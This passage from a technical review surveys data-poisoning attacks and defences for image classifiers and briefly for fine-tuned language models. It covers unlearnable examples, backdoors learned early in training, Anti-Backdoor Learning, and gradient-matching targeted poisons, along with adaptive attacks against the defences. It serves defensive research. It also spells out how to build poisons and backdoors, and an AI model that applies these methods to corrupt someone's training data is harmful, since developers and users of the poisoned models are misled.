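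The schedule alone does better than ideal early stopping did in the other two studies. On error-maximising poison it reaches 82.5%, while early stopping reached 57% and 62% with an oracle picking the best epoch. The schedule also doesn't need clean images to pick an epoch. It has two settings to choose, but Dang and colleagues found that 20 clean images were enough to choose them, and they used the same threshold for every poison.

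Used alone, the schedule did worst against synthetic perturbations, both on ResNet-18 and on average over six architectures (44.2%). This somewhat supports the idea of building poisons around what networks learn easily, although these patterns weren't the same as the region noise.

The schedule accounts for only part of the full pipeline's results. On the error-minimising poison, ordinary training with colour changes and greyscale gave 60.0% accuracy, about the same as the schedule alone, and combining them with the schedule gave roughly 80%. More familiar ways to limit overfitting barely helped. On the hardened poison, dropout gave 25.1% and the best weight-decay setting gave 23.5%.

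On clean data, using the schedule alone lowered accuracy by 10 points on ResNet-18 and by an average of 14.7 points over the six architectures. The alarm must go off on clean data too, or the run would be identical to ordinary training. This makes sense because a network that has learned the real classes also forms clusters. When 80% of the images carried the error-minimising poison, the schedule alone reached 72.5% accuracy, less than ordinary training. It is therefore worth using alone only if nearly all the data is poisoned.

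It also worked unevenly, reaching 79.4% on the error-minimising poison with one wide residual network but 37.4% with a slightly shallower one. Each run took about two hours, compared with 0.7 hours for ordinary training and 5.3 hours for adversarial training.

Dang and colleagues then tested adaptive poisons by training the surrogate with the staged schedule while they generated the perturbations. They conclude that knowing the defence doesn't help the owner. But two of the three adaptive poisons, both error-minimising, failed even against ordinary training, which reached 91.6% and 92.8% accuracy. Their failure against the staged schedule is therefore very little evidence that the schedule resists adaptive poisons.

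The third was an adaptive version of the hardened poison. It cut accuracy with the schedule alone to 54.6%, from 82.1% on the original version. But accuracy with ordinary training rose from 21.9% to 35.2%, so the owner would have to give up some protection against ordinary training to gain protection against the schedule. The full pipeline, which combines the schedule with augmentation and fine-tuning, reached 84.9% on the adaptive version, more than on the original. An owner who knows the schedule can apparently undo much of its benefit when it is used alone, but in this test could not defeat the full pipeline.

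### Two newer poisons

If a poison removed the information that a classifier needs, no schedule could bring it back. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, aim for something like this. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \max_c \, p(y=c \mid x)\right]$$

They estimate it from the labels of each image's neighbours, weighting closer neighbours more, and then perturb the images so that the labels of neighbouring images differ more. On CIFAR-10, this raised the estimate from 5.7% to 24.5%.

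A ResNet-18 trained entirely on these images reached 28.1% accuracy. The result for mixed data is more impressive. Training on a clean half of CIFAR-10 alone gave 91.2%, and adding the other half with the new poison lowered this to 69.7%. Adding it with an older error-minimising poison instead raised accuracy to 92.5%. The new method therefore gives some protection to owners whose images end up in a dataset with other people's.

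It probably doesn't make the images so unlearnable that no schedule could help. A Bayes error of 24.5% would still allow about 75% accuracy, far more than the 28.1% from ordinary training, though the comparison is rough because the estimate is for perturbed images and the test images are clean. Adversarial training on the poisoned images reached 74.5%, so much of the useful information is evidently still there, and an early checkpoint might recover some of it. Zhang and colleagues used one schedule in their main experiments, 100 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.1. They don't report peak accuracy for ordinary training, or any results with a changed schedule or a pre-trained network.

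The other new method starts from pre-trained networks. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) first tests five older poisons on a ResNet-18 with some of its pre-trained layers frozen. Freezing the first two blocks raised accuracy under one poison from 13.9% to 79.3%, and under an error-minimising poison from 18.5% to 64.9%. Freezing the last two blocks helped much less, and accuracy under the first poison was only 12.4%. On clean data, freezing the first two blocks lowered accuracy only from 93.4% to 90.5%.

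This agrees with Dang and colleagues' transplant experiment. Wang and colleagues explain the result by spatial frequency. Natural images have most of their energy in smooth, large-scale patterns, and pre-trained lower layers respond mainly to those. The perturbations are relatively stronger in fine detail, so the frozen layers mostly filter them out. Starting from a public pre-trained model and freezing its lower layers is also simpler for a defender than staged training, because it needs no alarm or rollback.

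An owner can respond by generating the perturbations on the pre-trained model the defender uses. This lowered accuracy to 28% when the defender started from exactly the same weights and trained only the upper layers. With other pre-trained weights, accuracy was 45% or more. This adaptation is fragile because the owner usually can't know which weights the defender will download.

Wang and colleagues designed their own poison, Shallow Semantic Camouflage, to depend less on particular weights. While generating the perturbations, they penalise the surrogate if the correlations between its lower-layer feature channels for a perturbed image differ from those that a fixed reference model computes for the clean image. The perturbation then has to keep these correlations close to those of the clean image and do its damage in the higher layers. They report that the poison remains effective on pre-trained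 networks with frozen lower layers, but their default test freezes only the first convolution and the first block. Freezing the first two blocks would be a harder test, because it had raised accuracy further on all five older poisons.

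## Image backdoors that are learned before the real task

Image classifiers trained from scratch usually learn a backdoor before they learn the real task, whereas early stopping relies on the opposite order. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine backdoor attacks and tracked the average training loss on poisoned and clean images separately. In every case, the loss dropped much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones over the first few epochs. For six of the nine attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

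Clean images vary, and some are hard to classify, whereas poisoned images share a trigger and a label. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can't avoid this difference, because a trigger that is hard to learn would need many more poisoned images to work. They also report that networks learn stronger attacks faster. Cinà and colleagues use the same idea to measure a model's vulnerability by how quickly its loss on backdoor examples falls as it learns them.

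An attack's speed is only loosely related to its strength, though. Of the three attacks that took longer than two epochs, two still succeeded on more than 99% of triggered test images by the end of training.

Stopping such a run after two epochs would leave the backdoor in place and lose much of the accuracy. Li and colleagues tracked the loss during training rather than the attack success rate. But when an attacker has mislabelled thousands of varied images, a network can hardly reach near-zero loss on them so quickly without using the trigger.

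### Widening the gap, then unlearning

Li and colleagues found that deleting the images with the lowest loss doesn't work well as a defence, even though poisoned images tend to have low loss early on. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and a few attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned images to succeed. If the defender waits until about epoch 20, many clean images have a low loss too.

Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, therefore has three steps:

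1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, replace each image's loss $\ell$ with $\text{sign}(\ell - 0.5)\,\ell$. An image with a loss above 0.5 affects training as usual. If its loss falls below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up.
2. After epoch 20, set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. For the remaining 80 epochs, lower the loss on the other images while raising it on the isolated ones, by minimising

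$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{isolated}}[\ell]$$

A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the labelled class a probability of about 61%. Step 1 keeps most clean images near that loss. It applies the same rule to poisoned images, but Li and colleagues find that the loss on those images falls too fast for the rule to keep it there.

The losses probably don't rise again because an image's push on the score for its class shrinks as the network grows more confident, as it did with unlearnable examples. The push is 0.39 at the threshold but only 0.01 at a probability of 99%, so very little can raise a loss that has dropped far below the threshold.

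Step 3 works surprisingly well given how few poisons it uses. The isolated set contains 500 images, while at least 4,500 of the 5,000 poisons remain among the rest. But the formula weights the two averages equally, so each isolated image counts 99 times as much as any other image. The remaining poisons have a combined weight of about 0.09, compared with 1 for the isolated set.

That combined weight rises to about 0.5 if half the dataset is poisoned and 0.7 if 70% is. With half the data poisoned, the method held the success rates of four attacks to between 5% and 27%. With 70% poisoned, two of them succeeded 62% and 69% of the time.

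In the main experiments, with 10% of the training data poisoned, the defence cut the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7%. Clean accuracy was 84.8%, slightly higher than the 83.6% without a defence. The most resistant attack still succeeded 29.8% of the time.

Anti-Backdoor Learning uses the loss to find poisons, as a detection defence does, but also changes how the rest of training runs. Unlike a filter, it leaves most of the poisons in the dataset. Li and colleagues also tried using it as a filter against BadNets, an attack whose trigger is a small patch. They isolated 20% of the images, threw them away and retrained from scratch. The backdoor then worked 11.2% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the full method, and accuracy was almost the same.

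Two methods that look for unusual internal representations detected BadNets and one other attack well, but did poorly on four attacks whose triggers were more complex or covered the whole image.

The timing of step 2 matters less than it did for the loss filter on Tk-Instruct, which worked after two epochs and failed after six. Switching to step 3 at epoch 10, 20, 30 or 40 always helped, though later switches gave slightly worse results. The modified loss function keeps the loss on clean images from falling as low as the loss on poisoned ones, so the defender has longer to act.

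### When the backdoor isn't learned first

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, tested the order of learning again with a different network, PreAct-ResNet18, and three attacks on CIFAR-10, varying the amount of poison and the strength of the trigger. In most cases the loss again fell faster on poisoned images than on clean images, and more poison or a stronger trigger made it fall even faster.

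They also compared the gradients, which describe how each image pushes the network's parameters. Poisoned images all push towards the same class, so their gradients point in more similar directions than those of clean images. Their gradients are also larger, especially early in training. But when only 0.1% of the data is poisoned, their combined effect is too weak to dominate the updates.

BadNets was the exception. In some runs, loss fell more slowly on its poisoned images than on clean ones, although the finished network still had a high attack success rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the patch is too small to withstand augmentation. A random crop can cut it off, and a flip moves it to the other side. Li and colleagues trained their undefended models without augmentation because it weakens backdoors. The lack of augmentation may be why their networks learned BadNets so quickly.

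Early stopping might therefore offer some protection against a small patch when the developer uses augmentation, but these experiments didn't test this. Augmentation doesn't necessarily defeat Anti-Backdoor Learning either. Li and colleagues used augmentation in all of their defended runs, and the method still reduced the BadNets attack success rate to 3.0%.

A larger problem for Anti-Backdoor Learning is that it can fail when an attacker poisons less of the data. Wu and colleagues tested it against an attack that adds a trigger to correctly labelled images of the target class. With 10% of the data poisoned, all 500 images the method isolated were poisoned. With 5%, none were, so it spent the rest of training unlearning clean images and left the backdoor intact. The 10% case is also unusually easy if the percentage refers to the whole dataset. Every image in the target class would then have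 the trigger, because each of CIFAR-10's ten classes makes up a tenth of the data.

### Why fine-tuned language models often learn triggers later

Fine-tuned language models often learn the real task before the backdoor, as the review classifiers did in the moderate-fitting experiments. This is most likely because pre-training makes the real task easier to learn, the same explanation suggested for the pre-trained VGG16 network. A pre-trained language model already represents the difference between praise and complaint, so fine-tuning mainly has to connect that difference to a label.

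In the linear model of learning speed, suppose a trigger is three times as strong as the clean pattern. By the time the model has learned 95% of the clean pattern, it has learned practically all of the trigger. If pre-training makes the clean pattern nine times as strong and leaves the trigger unchanged, the model has learned only 63% of the trigger when it has learned 95% of the clean pattern.

In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that pre-training affects how separate poisoned images are from clean ones in a network's features. They added BadNets poisons to CIFAR-10 and compared two ResNet-18 networks, one pre-trained on ImageNet and one randomly initialised. The poisoned images formed a fairly isolated group in the pre-trained network but were mixed in with the clean images in the other. The researchers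 conclude that fine-tuning starts with the task and the backdoor already separated, which makes the backdoor easier to defend against.

This comparison fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because it shows where the images lie in a two-dimensional map of the features, not how fast the network learned them. A network could keep the poisoned images separate and still learn them first. In fact, when Zhu and colleagues added a small side branch to pre-trained vision transformers and fine-tuned them on poisoned data, the branch learned the backdoor quickly.

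Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, got a different result when they trained only the final classifier on top of a pre-trained image encoder. In that setting, poisoned images were hard to tell from clean ones. A common clustering filter found 72% of BadNets poisons but none of the poisons from the Blended attack, which overlays a faint image on the whole picture. The backdoor's advantage in learning speed also varied from attack to attack, so a defence that relies on it can suppress the wrong examples.

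The amount of poison probably explains some of the remaining difference. The James Bond attack poisoned less than 0.1% of its dataset, while the main experiments in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* poisoned 10%. But the moderate-fitting experiments also poisoned 10%, and the model still learned the word trigger after the task, so this can't be the whole explanation. The learning rates also differ greatly. A direct test would train the same network on the same poisoned data at the same learning rate, with and without pre-training, and track the task and backdoor losses.

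Even after pre-training, the attack's success depends on the model. In Zhu and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, when 1% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on the largest of three vision transformers and less than 0.2% of the time on the other two. With 10% poisoned, it succeeded at least 97% of the time on all three.

### Letting a simpler model learn the backdoor

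Some defences deliberately train one model to pick up the backdoor early, so that they can keep it out of another. One is causality-inspired backdoor defence (CBD). *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) explains that CBD treats the trigger as a confounder, a factor that creates a misleading link between images and labels. As *Mendata* (2023) describes it, CBD first trains a model on the poisoned data for only five epochs so that it learns the backdoor. It then trains a second model for 100 epochs, adjusting the weight of each example so that the second model's internal features are independent of the first's.

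Zhu and colleagues' method, Trapping and Removing, does this inside one network. They add a shortcut from the input to the final classifier, alongside the main network. The two paths train together normally for one epoch, and the shortcut tends to learn the backdoor first because it is simpler. Extra loss terms then push the two paths towards different features and predictions, and keep the shortcut's training going in the same direction. After training, the defender deletes the shortcut.

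With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this method reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 94.5% to 0.4%, while accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%. In the same tests, the attacks still succeeded 28% of the time on average against Anti-Backdoor Learning and 35% against CBD. Zhu and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, so they may have tuned their own method more carefully. On a smaller network, their method made training about 27% longer, while CBD roughly doubled the time.

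The size of the shortcut can greatly affect how well the defense works. WaNet, an attack triggered by a slight warping of the image, succeeded 1.3% of the time with a two-block shortcut, 81.7% with one block, and 80.4% with three. Zhu and colleagues provide a rule for setting the size from the main network's design, which worked across their tests. But a defender facing an unfamiliar trigger cannot measure the attack success rate to find out whether the size is wrong.

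### Poisons designed to be learned slowly

An attacker who knows about these defences could try to slow down the learning of the poison. Zhu and colleagues tested such an attack, taking its form from one posed against CBD. The attacker knows the clean data and the victim's architecture but can't interfere with training. The attacker trains a surrogate model $f_\theta$ while adding a small perturbation $\delta_i$ to each poisoned image:

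$$\min_\theta \left[\sum_{\text{all}} L(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} H\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\right]$$

$H$ is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its prediction over many classes. The surrogate is trained to fit all the data, while the perturbations are optimized to keep its entropy high on the poisoned images. If the attack succeeded, the shortcut would have no clear backdoor to learn in the first epochs, and the main network might learn the backdoor instead.

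The test used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 8 on the 0–255 colour scale. The Trapping and Removing defence raised clean accuracy from 88.23% to 94.49% and cut attack success from 99.99% to 0%.

This test has a serious weakness, although the defence appears to succeed completely. The paper doesn't make clear whether the undefended result comes from a new model trained on the finished poisons or from the attacker's own surrogate, which trained for only ten epochs. The undefended model's low clean accuracy suggests that it was the surrogate, because undefended ResNet-18 models averaged about 94.5% under the paper's other attacks, and a defence would not normally raise accuracy by six points.

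If the 99.99% does come from the surrogate, the poisons might fail against any new model, with or without the defence. The researchers' own explanation supports this possibility, since they write that the optimised triggers become less effective when the model is retrained from new random parameters. The test lacked a full-length, undefended control run on the same poisons. The adaptive test of progressive staged training had a similar problem.

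The attacker also made a fairly limited effort, using a single surrogate network and taking three steps of size 0.001 in each update to a perturbation. If colour values run from 0 to 1, it would take about 30 full-size steps in the same direction to reach the permitted limit of 0.031. High entropy on one surrogate doesn't guarantee that a new network will learn the poison slowly from the start. A stronger attacker would use several surrogates, as Wallace and colleagues did for text, then confirm on a new network that the poison works and is slow to learn.

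Zhu and colleagues tried two other adaptive attacks. One aimed to stop the shortcut from learning the poison, but when they retrained the network with the defence, the shortcut still learned the poisoned images first. The other made poisoned images resemble clean ones in the network's features. It succeeded 80.8% of the time without the defence and 1.9% with it. Again, the undefended model's clean accuracy was only 75.6%.

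*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) reports a more convincing baseline for an adaptive attack on another training-time defence. The attacker knew the defender's network architecture and could use a trigger that covered the whole image. Without the defence, the model had a normal clean accuracy of 94.96% and an attack success rate of 99.70%, which the defence reduced to 1.02%. But the attack tried to keep poisoned images clustered together, so the result doesn't show how well a defence would withstand an attack that slows the learning of those images.

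An attacker probably doesn't need this kind of optimisation to make a network learn a backdoor more slowly. In BackdoorBench, networks trained with augmentation sometimes learned ordinary BadNets poisons more slowly than clean images, and the attack still worked. But the attacker can't slow the learning too much, because early stopping would then become a useful defence.

### The schedule can change a defence's measured cost

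A defender also needs to know how much a defence lowers clean accuracy. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) shows that the measured drop can depend on the learning-rate schedule used to train the victim model. Benchmarks usually compare a poisoned model's clean accuracy before and after the defence. If the original model was poorly trained, a defence that includes more training can raise its clean accuracy, which makes the measured drop negative.

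In BackdoorBench, the learning rate never falls for three of the 16 attacks, because the schedule first lowers it at epoch 100 and the run ends after 100 epochs. These runs are shortened versions of much longer ones, but the planned reductions stayed at their original epochs. The benchmark's default schedule lowers the rate gradually throughout training.

To separate the cost of a defence from the effects of poisoning, Xu and colleagues trained a "never-poisoned twin" of each model. (The twins contained at most ten poisoned images, because the software doesn't accept zero, and the researchers used only twins with less than 5% attack success.) They then swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets, and averaged the cost of three defences that fine-tune, prune or retrain a finished model:

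| Attack recipe | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before defence | Average cost of the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never falls (original) | 91.50% | −1.84 points |
| WaNet | Falls gradually (swapped) | 94.18% | +0.78 points |
| BadNets | Falls gradually (original) | 93.71% | +0.50 points |
| BadNets | Never falls (swapped) | 91.09% | −2.08 points |

In all 44 sets of runs, whether accuracy appeared to rise or fall depended on the schedule. On the poisoned WaNet model, the apparent gain shrank from 3.07 points to 0.25, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This matters for claims that a defence improves accuracy, and Xu and colleagues found two papers in which such claims depended on the faulty schedules. It doesn't change which defence looks best against a given attack, because all the defences start from the same model.

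WaNet installed its backdoor in eight of 11 runs with the original learning-rate schedule and in all 11 when the rate fell gradually. For BadNets, the three defences removed the backdoor in all 33 tests with the gradual schedule, but in only 15 of 33 when the rate never fell. So a schedule that helps the attacker plant one backdoor may make another easier to remove.

Xu and colleagues wrote down many of their predictions before running the experiments, though they kept the records themselves instead of using an outside registry. The prediction about the sign of the cost held, but several others failed:

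- When they repeated the schedule swap with 1% poison, most of the models never acquired a backdoor. They discarded the runs and counted all four predictions as failures.
- They expected fine-tuning to bring any model with low accuracy back to the same level. Three other ways of lowering the starting accuracy, including a run of only 30 epochs, produced an apparent gain but not the predicted level.
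- They predicted that increasing BadNets poison from 5% to 20% would raise the reported cost of defences. It fell for all eight. They then predicted a fall for two other attacks, and it didn't fall in any of the four comparisons.
- They predicted that two ways of setting a pruning threshold would give costs within a point of each other. On BadNets twins, the costs were 2.49 and 6.44 points.

The failures mostly weaken their explanation of how defences restore accuracy, and do not undermine the result of the schedule swap. The effect also appeared at a 5% poisoning rate and in tests with another dataset and another network.

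Anti-Backdoor Learning also did serious damage to the twins. It lowered accuracy by 33 points on BadNets twins and ruined 41 of 50 twins across several attacks. The method always treats 1% of the images as poisons, even when the dataset contains almost none, and then trains the network to get them wrong. Li and colleagues had reported that accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.1% to 88.4%, but Zhu and colleagues, using the same type of network, measured a drop from 91.2% to 70.4%. A developer who only suspects poisoning could therefore lose far more accuracy than Li and colleagues' results suggest.

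## Targeted image poisons and attackers who copy the victim's training

A targeted poison attack aims to make a network misclassify one particular photograph that never appears in its training data. The attacker slightly alters other photographs that the network will train on, and has to predict how training will respond to them. If the victim trains differently than predicted, the attack may fail, but it may work again once the attacker corrects the prediction.

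### How gradient matching works

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular bag. The attacker can make hard-to-see changes to a small share of the training images, usually less than 1%. The labels stay correct, so a person checking the data would find nothing wrong.

Training a network on the target photograph with the wrong label would teach it the wrong answer. The attacker can't add that photograph to the training data, but can alter other images until training on them moves the network's parameters in nearly the same direction. In one experiment, the altered images are correctly labelled photographs of Labradors, and the trained network classifies one specific photograph of an otter as a Labrador.

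Let $g_t$ be the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce and $g_p$ the combined gradient of the altered images. The attacker minimises

$$1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because the size of gradients changes so much during training that no fixed set of images could match it throughout. The attack goes like this:

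1. Train a surrogate on clean data and freeze its parameters.
2. Pick images from the class that the target should be mistaken for, and give each a small random perturbation.
3. Adjust the perturbations for 250 steps to bring the two gradients into line, keeping every change within the permitted limit.
4. Repeat from eight random starts and keep the best-aligned set.

Suppose the victim then takes a training step at learning rate $\eta$, and its gradient $g$ makes an angle $\varphi$ with $g_t$. The loss on the target with the wrong label changes by roughly

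$$-\eta\,\|g\|\,\|g_t\|\cos\varphi$$

This loss falls whenever the angle is below 90 degrees and the step is small enough for the approximation to hold. Training on clean data soon pushes the model away from the wrong label. Geiping and colleagues found that with the poisons included, training on average pushed it towards that label throughout.

As in the linear model, a lower learning rate would slow the attack and the learning of the real task together. Stopping early is more likely to help if the attack depends on the combined effect of many small updates.

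The attack succeeded about 90% of the time on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and no colour value changed by more than 16 out of 255. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, it succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images poisoned and no colour value changed by more than 8.

### What the attacker loses with the wrong surrogate

The attacker needs a surrogate because gradients depend on a network's parameters, and the victim hasn't trained its network yet. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) shows that, to a first approximation, a poison made on a surrogate does the most damage when its perturbation lines up with the gradient of the victim's loss. Cinà and colleagues report that poisoning also transfers better when the surrogate is about as complex as the victim's model.

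Data augmentation provides the clearest example of a mismatch. Geiping and colleagues made poisons for ten targets and tested each set on eight new networks:

| Attacker allows for random crops and flips | Victim uses them | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% |
| No | Yes | 32.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 91.25% |

The third row shows that nearly all of the protection from cropping and flipping depended on the attacker not expecting them. The first two rows alone would make them look like a strong defence. The standard errors are large (12 points in the second row and 6 in the third), but the pattern is clear.

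Deciding whether to use augmentation is harder for an attacker who doesn't know whether the victim augments its images. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) also found that targeted poisoning is sensitive to augmentation, and reported that an attacker without this knowledge got decent results by leaving augmentation out.

The victim's architecture also affects how often poisons work. On a benchmark with the tighter limit of 8, poisons made on a ResNet-18 worked 45% of the time on another ResNet-18, 36% on MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11. When the attacker used six surrogates, two of each type, the success rate rose to 35% on VGG11 and slightly on the other two. Geiping and colleagues also tried Google's Cloud AutoML, which doesn't disclose its training settings. Even with a limit of 32, the attacker's label was the top prediction in only one of five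 runs.

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced an attack for victims whose settings are unknown. It uses 24 surrogates at different stages of training, much as Wallace and colleagues did for text. For each surrogate, the attack simulates two training steps on the poisoned data and measures the loss on the target. It then adjusts the poisons to lower the average loss across all 24. The poisons were only somewhat less successful on victims with quite different learning rates and batch sizes. Poisons made with a single surrogate didn't work.

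### Forty epochs compared with 200

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, trained ResNet-18 on 100 published gradient-matching datasets. Each dataset had its own target and 500 poisons among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation limit of 8. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 45% of the time after a 200-epoch run, which reached 94.95% accuracy, and 25% of the time after a 40-epoch run, which reached 92.48%. The shorter schedule therefore prevented almost half of the successful attacks and took a fifth of the time, but it lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points.

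This is not quite a test of early stopping, because each run completed its own learning rate schedule. The short run cut the rate at epochs 25 and 35, and the long run at epochs 100 and 150. Stopping the long run at epoch 40 would have yielded a network still training at the full rate of 0.1, which would probably have been less accurate.

The result does suggest that the attack builds up over time. Geiping and colleagues normally trained their networks for 40 epochs, so their surrogates probably resembled the short-run victims more closely than the long-run ones. If so, the extra training helped the attacker more than the mismatch in length hurt, since the attack still did better on the long run.

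The protection also depends on how much the attacker can alter the images. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit from 8 to 16, the attack succeeded in 90% of 20 trials after only 40 epochs. An attacker can therefore more than offset the short schedule by making the poisons slightly more visible.

### Dropping isolated examples, or blurring every update

Yang and colleagues' defence, Effective Poison Identification (EPIC), is based on the observation that most of the poisons don't help the attacker. They searched for the smallest group of poisons that could make the attack succeed. This group included only 8% of the 500 poisons when the victim trained from scratch, but about 90% when the victim trained only the last layer of a known network.

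Their explanation is that small perturbations can bring only a few images close to the target's gradient in a large network. Those few start as different photographs and approach the target along different paths. After several epochs, their gradients no longer resemble one another or those of the rest of their class. This happens before the network starts to misclassify the target, so the defender has time to remove these images.

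EPIC first trains normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs. Then, within each class, it looks for a set $S$ of at most $k$ representative images, or medoids, whose gradients lie as close as possible to everyone else's:

$$\min_{|S|\le k} \; \sum_i \min_{j\in S} \|g_i - g_j\|$$

The program assigns every image to its nearest medoid and drops any medoid with no other image assigned to it. It repeats this every two epochs in the short training run and every ten in the long one. To save time, it compares gradients only at the network's last layer, which capture most of the variation.

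Yang and colleagues tried dropping the examples with the highest loss or lowest confidence, but this removed more clean images and missed many of the effective poisons.

They compared EPIC with DP-SGD, a form of training that comes from research on privacy. DP-SGD caps the length of each gradient at some value $C$ and then adds random noise:

$$\tilde g = g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g\|}\right) + \text{noise}$$

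The cap limits the influence of unusual examples, and the noise obscures the small, consistent pushes that gradient matching relies on. The original method caps each example's gradient separately, but some poisoning defences cap the gradient of a whole batch.

These are the results for the 100 datasets, with the lightest and heaviest versions of EPIC (medoids making up 10% and 30% of the data) and two older filters:

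| Defence | Success, 40 epochs | Accuracy | Success, 200 epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.48% | 45% | 94.95% |
| EPIC, 10% | 2.7% | 90.92% | 2.3% | 92.50% |
| EPIC, 30% | 1.0% | 87.03% | 0.7% | 87.05% |
| DP-SGD | 2% | 70.34% | 2% | 80.71% |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.13% | 10% | 92.99% |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.20% | 11% | 90.88% |

Shortening the run from 200 epochs to 40 lowers accuracy by about 2.5 points, the same as running light EPIC for 200 epochs. The attack still works 25% of the time after the short run, compared with 2.3% with EPIC, but the short run takes 15 minutes instead of 1 hour 50 minutes.

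DP-SGD stops the attack about as well as light EPIC but lowers accuracy by 14 to 22 points. Geiping and colleagues had found a similar trade-off at the limit of 16, where reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. Training for longer recovered about ten points of accuracy for DP-SGD without helping the attacker, whereas it did help the attacker when there was no defence.

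Only the shorter run is a schedule defence. EPIC is a hybrid because it uses gradients during training to identify suspicious examples, then removes them. DP-SGD belongs to neither family because it changes every update without singling out any example or altering the schedule.

Every defence that Yang and colleagues ran for both 40 and 200 epochs did about as well or better on the longer run. They still warn that a defence that works for 40 epochs may not work for 200, because the attack on an undefended model gets stronger with longer training. This warning is sensible, but it matters more for defences that were too slow to test for 200 epochs, such as deep k-NN, a nearest-neighbour filter that took almost two and a half hours for 40.

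They did not test EPIC against an adaptive attack. They argue that such an attack would need effective poisons with similar gradients, which would take a lot of computation to make and might weaken the attack. That is plausible, but Koh and colleagues' attack beat earlier filters by clustering its poisons, so EPIC could do worse against a serious attempt to cluster poisons by their gradients.

### Retraining the surrogate with the victim's defence

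Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) argue in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that an attacker with an ordinary surrogate will compute the wrong perturbations after most changes to the victim's training, including new augmentations, learning rates or optimiser settings. They therefore let the attacker train the surrogate with exactly the victim's defence and settings.

A defence often called adversarial poisoning creates poisons during training, without changing the training schedule. It splits each batch at random into pretend targets and images to poison. It runs five steps of a poisoning attack against the current network, then trains on the altered images and the targets with their correct labels. The network learns to give the right answer despite perturbations of this kind.

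The researchers attacked the defence by retraining the surrogate with it and then making gradient-matching poisons on that surrogate. The ordinary attack had succeeded in 90% of 20 trials on an undefended ResNet-18, but the adapted attack succeeded in none of 20 trials on the defended network. That result is still compatible with a true success rate as high as 14%. The defence lowered accuracy from 92.01% to 88.32% and increased training time from 16 minutes to over four hours.

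They attribute the result to a change in the network's features. The poisons shift an undefended network's boundary between the two classes so that the target falls on the wrong side, but they hardly move the defended network's boundary. The defended network treats poisons that resemble the target's class as mislabelled members of that class, so it still classifies the target correctly. Copying the defence gives the attacker a better estimate of the victim's gradients, but the copied network's features are just as hard to exploit.

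The researchers also tried including the defence's random perturbations in the poison-making step. This weakened the attack because it made the optimisation too difficult. A better optimiser might produce a stronger attack, so the result doesn't prove that the defence is secure. Some of the paper's other results are weaker evidence because the attacker didn't adapt to the defence. For example, the MetaPoison success rate fell from 69.5% to 10%, but those poisons were downloaded ready-made.

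DP-SGD did much worse when the victim trained only the last layer of a network the attacker knew. An attack that surrounds the target's features with poisons still succeeded 85% of the time when DP-SGD added enough noise to lower accuracy from 92% to 70%. Two filters stopped the same attack completely with almost no loss of accuracy. Attackers can also adapt to DP-SGD by adding similar noise to the gradients of their surrogate model.

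The claim that most changes to training weaken a poison seems too broad. It fits the augmentation experiment well, but MetaPoison's poisons held up against large changes in learning rate, and gradient matching worked better when the training run was five times the usual length. Geiping and colleagues also don't report how an ordinary surrogate compared with a retrained one against their defence, so their results don't show how much the defence depends on the attacker not expecting it.

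### A fair test of early stopping

The same test would work for a schedule defence. Let $A(s, v)$ be the attack success rate when the surrogate trains on schedule $s$ and the victim on schedule $v$. Then

$$\text{apparent gain} = A(\text{full}, \text{full}) - A(\text{full}, \text{early})$$

$$\text{lasting gain} = A(\text{full}, \text{full}) - A(\text{early}, \text{early})$$

Crops and flips appeared to gain 67.5 points, but only 8.75 points remained once the attacker used them too. The same two measurements for early stopping would show whether it removes the poison's effect or only works against an attacker who doesn't expect it.

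The surrogate would need to use the same stopping epoch, learning rates and augmentation as the victim, and the attacker should probably also match gradients at several of the surrogate's earlier checkpoints. As with Tk-Instruct, a control run on clean data would distinguish errors caused by the poison from an undertrained network's ordinary mistakes.

None of these studies ran this comparison, though others may have. Their best evidence on targeted poisons is indirect and comes from two experiments.

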